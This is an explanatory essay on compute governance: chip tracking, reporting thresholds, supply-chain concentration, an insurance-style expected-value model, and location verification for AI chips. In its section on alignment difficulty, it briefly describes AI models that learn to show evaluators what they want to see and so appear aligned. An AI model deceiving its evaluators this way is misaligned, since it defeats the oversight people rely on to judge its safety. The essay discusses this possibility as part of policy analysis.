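# Compute governance as insurance against not knowing how hard AI alignment is

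## What the claim says and why it concerns computer chips

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power, or knowledge about it, to monitor, steer or limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means both computing power and the specialised chips that supply it, which companies use to train and run AI models. Most proposals are some mix of tracking AI chips, requiring developers to report very large training runs, and requiring cloud companies, which rent out chips, to identify their customers.

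Advocates of compute governance argue that governments should build the tools for it now, before anyone knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI systems do what people want, because the tools will be useful either way. If the problem proves hard, governments could use them to slow AI development while researchers catch up. If it proves easy, the tools would still help keep powerful systems away from terrorists and hostile states, and might stop a small group from using such systems to entrench itself in power.

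Most of the people who have to judge this claim are not AI researchers. A legislator may have to vote on a reporting rule, or a foundation may have to decide whether to fund work on chip tracking or something else. They cannot settle the technical dispute, and much of the claim's appeal is that they supposedly do not have to. But they do need to know roughly what the dispute is about and why the proposed remedy targets hardware.

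### How hard alignment might be

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on examples and feedback until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. The problem arises because good performance does not establish what the model has learned to aim at.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on a thread by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, sets out a scale of how hard alignment might be. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align "transformative" AI, roughly a system powerful enough to change the course of the world.

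At level 2, near the easy end, reinforcement learning from human feedback is enough. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This could work if models lean naturally towards simple and honest strategies. The remaining dangers come mostly from people, who may misuse an obedient system or train it to pursue a crude target.

At level 6, in the middle of the scale, feedback on behaviour is no longer enough. A model that understands its own situation learns to show evaluators what they want to see, and even perfect feedback does not stop it from doing so. Developers would need tools that look inside the model, find the processes associated with deception and penalise them.

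At level 9, no amount of adjustment would align a system built by deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and researchers would have to start again with a different approach. Only level 10, where alignment is impossible in principle, is harder.

Researchers can't simply find out which level is the true one, partly because a technique too weak to solve the problem can still make a model look aligned for a while. They would expect to see a well-behaved chatbot at level 2, and also at level 6 before anything went wrong. The required level may also rise as models become more capable, so success with one generation is weak evidence of success with the next. The essay, written in the time of GPT-4, places the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3, which may have been enough for GPT-4 but not for its successors.

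People also disagree about how good a solution has to be. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and his colleagues hold that no known method will work on systems of unlimited ability, but that none needs to. They think it would be enough to align a system that can take over alignment research. Someone who accepts this will consider the problem much easier than someone who demands a method that never fails.

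Two of the essay's observations matter for policy. First, the misuse risk from an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align, so the easier alignment is, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from misuse. Second, a strategy that is beneficial or even necessary in an easy scenario can be disastrous in a hard one. For example, helping a careful developer release its system before a careless one does looks sensible at level 2 but might be fatal at level 9. Advocates present compute governance as a measure that would help both in the hard case, where alignment proves difficult or is not solved in time, and in the easy case, where ordinary methods suffice, so policymakers would not have to bet on which case will occur.

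### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in theory try to regulate any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for choosing chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. To show how much compute matters, they note that the amount used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, and had grown by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, because larger training runs kept producing better models. They then argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They grade compute, data, algorithms and talent on each of these four properties. Compute gets the top grade on all four, and no other input gets it on any.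 Data and algorithms score low on detectability, for example, and talent scores low on quantifiability.

The grades are the authors' judgements, and the authors have interests that could bias them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that several of the paper's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion on that ground healthy. Readers can still check the reasoning behind each grade.

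Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, which can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households and needs permits, cooling and a grid connection. The world's stock of AI chips came to more than 15 million "H100 equivalents" (units of one widely used Nvidia chip) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. More importantly, a satellite image of a building does not show what its computers are doing. To learn that, a regulator needs the owner to report it, and the owner needs a way to tell AI training apart from customers'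 other workloads.

Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a thing. A chip sits in one place and has a finite capacity, so whoever holds it can cut off another user by disconnecting the machine. But once inventors publish an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Trained models are also hard to restrict, because thieves can steal the files and a developer who releases them cannot take them back.

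Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector with access can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Outsiders can make only a much rougher count. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI estimates who owns which chips from financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Epoch warns that its sales figures often carry significant uncertainty, because companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods. It also does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China, which are the ones a regulator would most like to know about.

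### How few companies make and own the chips

The fourth property, concentration, strengthens the other three because a government that can reach a handful of firms can reach nearly all the world's advanced chips.

ASML, a Dutch company at the far end of the supply chain, was in 2024 the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that chipmakers could manage without these machines, though with a significant loss of efficiency. The most relevant buyer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of the pure-play foundry market, meaning contract manufacturing of chips, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier (Lahiri, *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). Samsung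 came second with about 6.4%. TrendForce, another market research firm, counts a little differently and put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, a record in its own series (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

Both figures cover all chips, including simple ones for household electronics, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the chips that matter here. For the more advanced production processes alone, Sastry and colleagues cite a share of about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. A buyer whom TSMC turned away could not easily go elsewhere, because supply is slow to expand. TSMC's most advanced lines were running at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026 to meet demand for AI servers, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

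China is the obvious alternative source. Its three largest foundries together held about 8.5% of the market in that quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to the TrendForce data reported in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). This decline does not show that Chinese chipmaking is shrinking, because the figures are shares of revenue in a market that AI demand has expanded. SMIC, the largest of the three, had record sales.

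AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed close to the processor. Three firms supply practically all of it. SK hynix took about 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Sastry and colleagues, using sources from 2021 and 2023, estimated that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Google and Amazon now have their own AI chips in their data centres, so a scheme that covered only Nvidia's products would miss them.

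Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All five are American, so the US government can regulate the companies that own most AI compute on its own authority. It needs other governments' help to regulate most of the manufacturers, which are largely in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

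### The tools

Chip tracking would start with a registry that records who owns each high-end AI chip as it leaves the factory and changes hands. Location verification would add a check on where a chip is, usually by measuring how long it takes to respond to a signal.

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must notify or answer to an authority. Regulators measure this compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

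A know-your-customer rule, like those in banking, would require a cloud provider to establish who is renting its chips and who owns or controls that customer. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that such a rule would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers if it applied only to direct buyers of large amounts of computing.

These tools all give governments information. Stopping a project requires more, such as the legal power to withhold chips or shut down a training run. The claim that the tools will be useful assumes that a government would have that power and use it.

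### An "Off Switch" for people who doubt the problem

The most direct statement of the claim comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the research agenda of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The team itself has few doubts about how hard alignment is. It thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would by default lead to human extinction if companies built it soon. It wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development, perhaps for decades.

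It also acknowledges that the political will for a halt does not exist, so its main request is only to keep that option open. The team calls this an Off Switch, meaning the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide if a legitimate authority decides to. The details, including how governments would use controls on chips to enforce a long halt, are still open research questions.

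The team argues that even doubters have reasons to support the switch. A government that can monitor frontier AI projects, evaluate them and enforce limits on them could use the same abilities against terrorism, geopolitical destabilisation, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use of AI systems. Building the switch commits nobody to a halt, and people can want it without accepting MIRI's estimate of the risk. The switch could also have levels, with halts of different lengths covering different activities, so that governments could respond differently to human misuse and to an AI system out of control. Governments would have to build the switch before they needed it.

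The point about commitment seems right, since someone who opposes a halt today can consistently want the world to be capable of one. The point about other threats is much less developed. The team lists the threats in a few sentences and does not explain how oversight of large AI projects would stop, say, a terrorist group from running a model that somebody else has already released. It rates the risk of misuse as low in its Off Switch scenario and high in a world of light regulation like the present one, but in the Off Switch scenario the world has built the switch and then halted development. A doubter would presumably build the switch and let AI development continue, and the team does not rate the risk in that case. It also lists the viability of compute governance among its open questions.

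The team concedes that a switch could serve authoritarian ends, but argues that careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce the danger. Sastry and colleagues also list the centralisation of power as a risk of compute governance. The team rates four catastrophic risks for its preferred scenario, and puts the lock-in of a bad regime at medium and the other three at low. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should give that risk more weight than MIRI does, because they see much less danger of extinction to set against it.

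## Setting out the decision as an insurance calculation

A policymaker has to put the risk of tyranny, the risk of extinction and the cost of running a regulator on a common scale to compare them. The usual method is to add up the losses the tools would prevent, allow for the chance that the tools fail, and subtract the harm and expense they would cause. Every number is a guess, but writing the guesses down shows which ones the conclusion depends on.

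### Two claims that sound alike

A homeowner who buys fire insurance expects to lose money on it in most years, and people don't call the purchase foolish just because there was no fire. If compute governance is insurance in this sense, a government should build it because the consequences would be so bad if alignment turned out to be hard. If alignment turns out to be easy, the government will have spent its money for little or nothing.

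Advocates often make the stronger claim that the tools would be valuable in every case. The tools would then be more like a garden hose that someone buys partly in case of fire, which is worth its price even if the house never burns.

To show that the tools are good insurance, an advocate has to show that the hard case is likely enough and bad enough to justify them. The claim that they are valuable in every case needs separate evidence that the benefit in the easy case alone outweighs all the tools' drawbacks, including the harm if somebody abuses them. In its appeal to doubters, MIRI does not indicate how large that benefit would be.

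The difference matters most for people who are confident that alignment is easy. They have little reason to insure against the chance that it is hard, so only the stronger claim could persuade them.

### A worked example

The expected value of building the tools, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is, can be written as:

value = q[pH + (1 − p)M] − aA − C

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
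|---|---|---|
| p | the chance that alignment is hard | 0.3 |
| q | the chance that the tools exist and work when governments need them, and that governments use them | 0.25 |
| H | the harm that working tools would avoid in the hard case | 100 |
| M | the harm that working tools would avoid in the easy case | 10 |
| a | the chance that somebody abuses the tools | 0.1 |
| A | the harm that the abuse would do | 20 |
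| C | the premium, which is what the tools cost in every case | 3 |

The values are invented for illustration. The units are arbitrary too, so only the ratios between H, M, A and C matter.

The part in brackets is the average payoff from tools that work, 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The tools work only a quarter of the time, which reduces this to 9.25. Subtracting 2 for the average harm from abuse and 3 for the premium leaves +4.25, so on these numbers a government should build the tools.

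The tools have a value of 0.25 × 100 − 5 = +20 in the hard case and 0.25 × 10 − 5 = −2.5 in the easy case. On these numbers they are good insurance, even though they are a net loss in the easy case. To break even there, they would have to avoid twice as much harm (M = 20) or be twice as likely to work (q = 0.5).

The overall result also turns negative if q falls below about 0.135, a little over half the assumed value, and q depends heavily on whether rules survive a change of government. The break-even point for p is about 0.11, so someone who puts the chance of hard alignment at 5% should reject the tools unless they disagree with some of the other numbers. Legislators therefore don't need to know how hard alignment is, but they do need to think the hard case is more than a remote possibility.

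Homeowners buy insurance even though it loses them money on average, because they could not afford to rebuild after a fire. A government might likewise want compute governance tools even if the formula gave a slightly negative answer. But the same caution is also a reason to worry that the tools could be abused, because a lasting dictatorship would be as hard to recover from as many AI disasters.

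### How much rests on the size of the stakes

Some advocates think the stakes are so large that the other numbers hardly matter. In *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while building their capacity to regulate it later. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about fifteen years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it. They conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on keeping their options open, and that even a policy with a 95% chance of being a waste of money would be justified "a thousand times over".

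In the formula, a 95% chance of waste corresponds roughly to q = 0.05. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the value is then −3.15, and H would have to be about 310 instead of 100 to break even. Winter and Bullock would presumably reply that H is far larger. If transformative AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution, as they suppose, the tools might prevent a loss thousands of times larger than any regulator's budget.

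That reply works well against C, which doesn't grow with the importance of AI, but is much weaker against A. The more important AI becomes, the more someone would gain by seizing the means of controlling it. If abuse would do as much harm as the tools could prevent in the hard case (A = 100), a one-in-ten chance of abuse lowers the value of the worked example to −3.75. Multiplying H and A by the same large number would then make the result worse.

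Winter and Bullock say that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off and transformative systems were clearly not coming. The formula leaves this possibility out. If that outcome had a 50% chance, the expected payoff from the tools would halve and the worked example would come out slightly below zero, at about −0.4. Few people who follow AI closely would now put the chance that high, but a legislator who does has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on their view of alignment.

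H and M also have to be measured against what governments could do without the new tools. The US government already has some relevant powers. In 2026 export controls led to a weeks-long suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Those steps restricted the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones, so they do not cover a large part of H. They may cover more of M, since misuse mostly involves models that people can already use.

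### Different difficulties call for different policies

AI governance as a whole can be useful whether alignment is easy or hard, even if no single measure is useful in both cases. The issue came up in the June 2024 discussion of *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (sammyboiz, 2024), a post urging effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their resources) to put more effort into regulation and a pause. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, agreed with the post, partly because alignment had proved harder than people thought. Matthew Barnett replied that alignment looked a good deal easier than people had expected in 2015, because current language models generally did what users meant and did not resist being shut down. Another participant objected that those models could barely pursue goals at all, so their good behaviour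 was weak evidence.

A third commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, suggested that the disagreement made no difference, since both sides had reason to favour governance over technical work. Barnett answered that it affects which governance work to do. If alignment is very difficult, the priority is probably to be able to delay AI until developers can be reasonably confident that it is safe. If alignment is very easy, it is probably more important to keep AI away from rogue actors and to make a catastrophic war less likely.

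Barnett's point is a problem for anyone who argues that because governance is generally useful, it has value in every case. A means of delay and a means of stopping misuse might share some parts, such as a record of who owns the chips, but advocates have to show this for each tool. If they can't, they should treat the two benefits as coming from separate programmes, each with its own premium.

SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare whole strategies in much the same spirit. They take three that they think underlie most work on AI governance:

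- Cooperative Development, in which several developers build defensive technologies under fairly flexible regulation.
- Strategic Advantage, in which one country or a small coalition tries to be first to build advanced, aligned AI.
- Global Moratorium, in which governments agree to slow or halt the most advanced development, by capping the compute used in training, controlling sales of high-performance hardware, or both.

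They then ask which strategy would be best at each level of the same ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, and for different arrival dates of transformative AI. Cooperative Development does best when alignment is easy and there are decades to prepare. Strategic Advantage does better when there is less time or alignment is moderately hard, especially if international cooperation looks unlikely. When alignment is close to infeasible (level 8 and above) and transformative AI is less than about ten years off, they generally favour a moratorium, because a race would end in disaster for everyone, whoever won. A moratorium also becomes more attractive on extremely short timelines even if alignment is easy, since the world would have little time to adapt to misuse of the technology.

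The authors present these judgements as a coloured chart and do not derive them from a model. The chart assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader initially had no preference among them, which the authors call unrealistic. It also gives the best strategy for someone who knows how hard alignment is and how much time is left, but policymakers know neither. Someone who averaged over the possibilities would probably favour a moratorium more often than the chart suggests, because the losses are so much larger when alignment is hard.

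The formula assumes that tools that fail have no effect, but they could do harm. SammyDMartin and colleagues warn that a moratorium could be much worse than not attempting one if it slows the most cautious developers more than the others. If a failed attempt did 10 units of harm in the hard case, the value in the worked example would fall from +4.25 to +2.

The chart also shows how much the formula loses by having only two cases. In the middle of the difficulty scale, techniques that are still experimental would be enough if developers had time to finish them and then used them. A slowdown of a year or two might be decisive there, but it would do little at level 9, where deep learning itself is the obstacle. Compute controls that could hold for a short while but not for decades might therefore be most valuable at moderate difficulty. Suppose the chances of easy, moderate and hard alignment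 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the payoffs from working tools are 10, 80 and 30. The overall value is then +3.75, not far from the original figure, but more than two-thirds of the expected payoff comes from the moderate case. Someone who believed those numbers would design the tools for a brief slowdown and worry less about enforcing a halt that lasts a generation.

### The value of being able to wait

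A government that builds the tools can wait for better evidence before deciding whether to slow AI down. The ability to act on that evidence has value in itself, which economists call option value.

Suppose a halt would save 100 units if alignment is hard and waste 60 if it is easy, because medical advances and economic growth would arrive later. With a 0.3 chance that alignment is hard, a halt ordered today is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60, or −12, so the government should not order one. But if it could wait until the evidence showed whether alignment is hard, it would halt only in the hard case, and that option would be worth 0.3 × 100, or 30. Without the tools to enforce a halt, it would have to start building them after it had the evidence, probably too late.

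The evidence is unlikely to be conclusive. If it points to the right answer 80% of the time in both cases, the option is worth 15.6 instead of 30. If it is right less than about 58% of the time, the government would do better to ignore it and never halt.

With the same imperfect evidence, the hard-case payoff in the original formula falls from 100 to 80. The easy-case payoff falls from 10 to −2, because a one-in-five chance of a needless halt lowers it by 12. The overall value drops from +4.25 to +0.65. The value of the tools therefore depends a good deal on how well people can tell the hard case from the easy one, which may be difficult because a model can look well behaved in either. Research that made the two easier to tell apart would make compute governance more valuable, even if the chips and laws stayed the same.

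More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for an option of this kind in July 2026. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorses the request, stresses that the letter does not call for a change of pace now. The employees want governments involved because of competition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab is in a position to slow down alone. The request does not specify which tools to develop, so the letter is evidence of demand for the option, but not for compute governance in particular.

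An option is also worth less if nobody can agree on when to use it. In a shorter version of the argument for optionality, Bullock (2026) says the approach is better than the status quo "under most worldviews". One reader commented that the argument usefully separates the decision to build capacity from the decision to use it, and that the second will be harder. The worked example includes all of that difficulty in q. A government with excellent chip tracking would get very little of H if it spent three years arguing over whether a warning sign was real.

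### Tools that get used because they exist

Building the tools may also change what governments want to do. Winter and Bullock call this the objection to "giving the government a hammer", because regulators with the power to intervene may start to see reasons to intervene everywhere. In the formula, a and the chance of a needless halt therefore depend partly on the decision to build, and a critic who thinks regulators are prone to this should raise both.

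Their main answer is democratic oversight by elected bodies such as Congress. They admit they can't promise that new powers would never be abused, but they argue that an unprepared government might do more harm. If public demand for regulation surges, officials with no practice and little information are likely to write clumsy rules. Bullock suggests that companies might then prefer a government able to regulate in a competent, targeted way. The benefit of having a prepared government doesn't depend on alignment being hard, so it belongs in M. It is one of the better reasons to think M is larger than the worked example assumes.

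They also answer that the measures they propose are mild. They recommend reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protections, model evaluations, better hiring and stronger security at AI companies. They left out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents.

This is a sensible way to keep the risk of abuse low, but it limits what the tools can do. Of those measures, only the reporting rules overlap much with compute governance, and they cannot stop a training run. The tools that could enforce a slowdown, such as powers to withhold chips or shut down data centres, are close to the emergency powers that Winter and Bullock left out. An advocate who takes H from the strong tools and A from the mild ones will get a favourable result for a package that nobody has proposed. The worked example, with H at 100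 and A at only 20, may already do this to some extent.

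## Tracking chips: registries and location checks

Chip tracking is among the milder tools, but the stronger ones depend on it. To cap the size of AI training runs, officials would need to know which data centres hold enough chips to exceed the cap. Most other rules also can't be enforced on chips that officials have lost track of.

Governments lose sight of many chips soon after the first sale. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that will use them, and others to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or to distributors that supply many small resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, can look up what exporters have shipped. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that these records add up shipments over time and don't show what a buyer still has.

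### A registry and the ways to check it

A registry would need each chip's serial number, location and owner, and owners would have to report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. Each chip's first entry is easy because few factories make them. Later entries depend on resellers and foreign governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all of them would cooperate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. He rates registries near-term, the second most ready category, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

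Someone then has to check that the registry's entries are true. An auditor can follow a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records, but smugglers can forge documents. Inspectors can also visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the registry, a check that is harder to fool, though not impossible. US prosecutors have accused people linked to Super Micro of using a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real servers and putting them on dummies, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has moved the labels.

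Video inspections are cheaper. An auditor can tell staff which rack to open, or ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute old or AI-generated footage.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the chips' owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from China in time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

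Random requests are much better at catching large diversions than small ones. If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, a request for 20 chosen at random has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 18%.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers, shell companies |
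| On-site inspection | Established | High | Dummy servers, moved serial numbers |
| Remote video | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Replicas with the right serial numbers |
| Delay-based location checks | Novel | High | Stolen keys, compromised servers |

The maturity and effectiveness ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements. The "high" ratings for the two novel methods are predictions, because export regulators don't yet use either.

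All of these checks start from declared chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities. Power use can help reveal an undeclared data centre, though Ansari notes that it isn't enough on its own to distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

### Measuring distance by delay

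An inspection shows where a chip was on one day. Delay-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, could check every day without a visit.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number. The server signs the message cryptographically, so the chip can confirm that the request is genuine.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.
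3. The server checks the signature, which establishes which chip holds the key.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The maximum distance is the signal's speed multiplied by the round-trip time, divided by two. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the first limit and 100 km to the second.

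Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the mainland beyond it. The method leaves much less margin for delay near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, the time a signal would take to cover that distance and back through straight fibre, to rule out a chip in China. Real networks take detours and the chip needs time to sign its answer, so a chip that really is in Hanoi might well fail.

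A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Leaving an ordinary computer in Malaysia to forward the challenge to a chip in China therefore doesn't work, because the message still has to travel to China and back. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could still use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip look closer than it is. This could work if inspectors estimate distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum. Inspectors could prevent it by relying only on the speed of light, but that would give a looser limit on how far away the chip might be. Slowing replies on purpose would help smugglers only if inspectors excused slow replies, so a chip that can't prove it is close enough must fail the check.

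The system looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Both papers take their figures from a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, so the estimates are not independent, but even the highest is tiny compared with a chipmaker's profits. Researchers have shown the method working on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari rates software versions as near-term but says versions with strongly tamper-resistant hardware still need research.

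### Making sure the right chip answers

The measurement shows how far away the secret key is, so someone who copied the key from a chip into another device could leave that device in Malaysia to answer the challenges and send the chip anywhere.

Tee and Happel (2026) explain in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's key storage is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically holds the chip. They suggest that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract the keys. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. A state is therefore more likely to try this than a small trader.

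Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the slight physical differences that imperfect manufacturing creates between chips of the same model. Their program makes different parts of a graphics processing unit (GPU) race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint. The server sends a number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race, so a thief can't store one fingerprint and replay it. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it.

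The experiment used 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, or 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, eight runs formed the record and the other two tested whether the chip could be identified. A single run picked the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%, so the test is too small to rule out an error rate of around 1%. It also doesn't show whether a fingerprint survives shipping, ageing or a change in temperature. According to the paper, the function needs larger trials and repeated attempts to break it.

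Timing is a more awkward problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, whereas the distance calculation depends on a few milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. The paper notes that overclocking, or running the chip above its normal speed, could give cheats this extra time. For now, the fingerprint is therefore more promising as an occasional check on a chip's identity than as part of the distance measurement.

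### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software for monitoring fleets of its chips. It described the software as optional and read-only, and said its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. A Reuters story, reprinted by Republic World as *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, reported that the software could use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country a chip was in.

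The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers install a program that collects data on temperature, errors and power use, and cryptographically confirms that each chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The Nvidia post announcing the general release describes these checks in detail but doesn't mention measuring location from delays.

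Nvidia was also more cautious in public than in private, by Congressman Bill Foster's account. Foster sponsors the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had agreed in technical talks that the company could comply. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

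By November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the US to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

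Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were worth four H100s, they would make up less than 3% of the world's stock of over 15 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia had not disclosed what would happen to a provider that refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but it could stop selling to that provider. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that the company had stopped selling to a customer after some inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

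### Silent chips and false alarms

The new owner of a chip smuggled into China will probably disconnect it from the checking system, so inspectors will see only that it has stopped responding. A chip will also stop responding if it is broken, switched off, in storage or in a data centre deliberately isolated from the internet. A registry has to record these cases so that inspectors don't mistake ordinary maintenance for smuggling.

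Location checks can't detect chips that go missing in transit, because a chip can't respond until somebody installs it and connects it to a network. Smuggling typically happens before then, when shell companies relabel goods and forward them. The registry could close part of this gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first response, with an inspection if the chip misses it.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but its cryptographic checks work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This seems to be a limit of Fleet Intelligence rather than of the chips, since the researchers' demonstration used H100s and Nvidia was looking at options for earlier generations in 2025. Until the checks cover older chips, a dashboard can list one as present without proving that it is genuine.

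False alarms matter because compliant chips should greatly outnumber diverted ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 chips have gone to China, and a location check catches all 100 but also wrongly fails 1% of the rest. It will produce about 1,100 alarms, and only one in eleven will be real. If errors are random, a second check will remove almost all the false alarms. But a badly routed network connection will make the same compliant data centre fail every day, and an inspector will eventually have to visit or ask for video.

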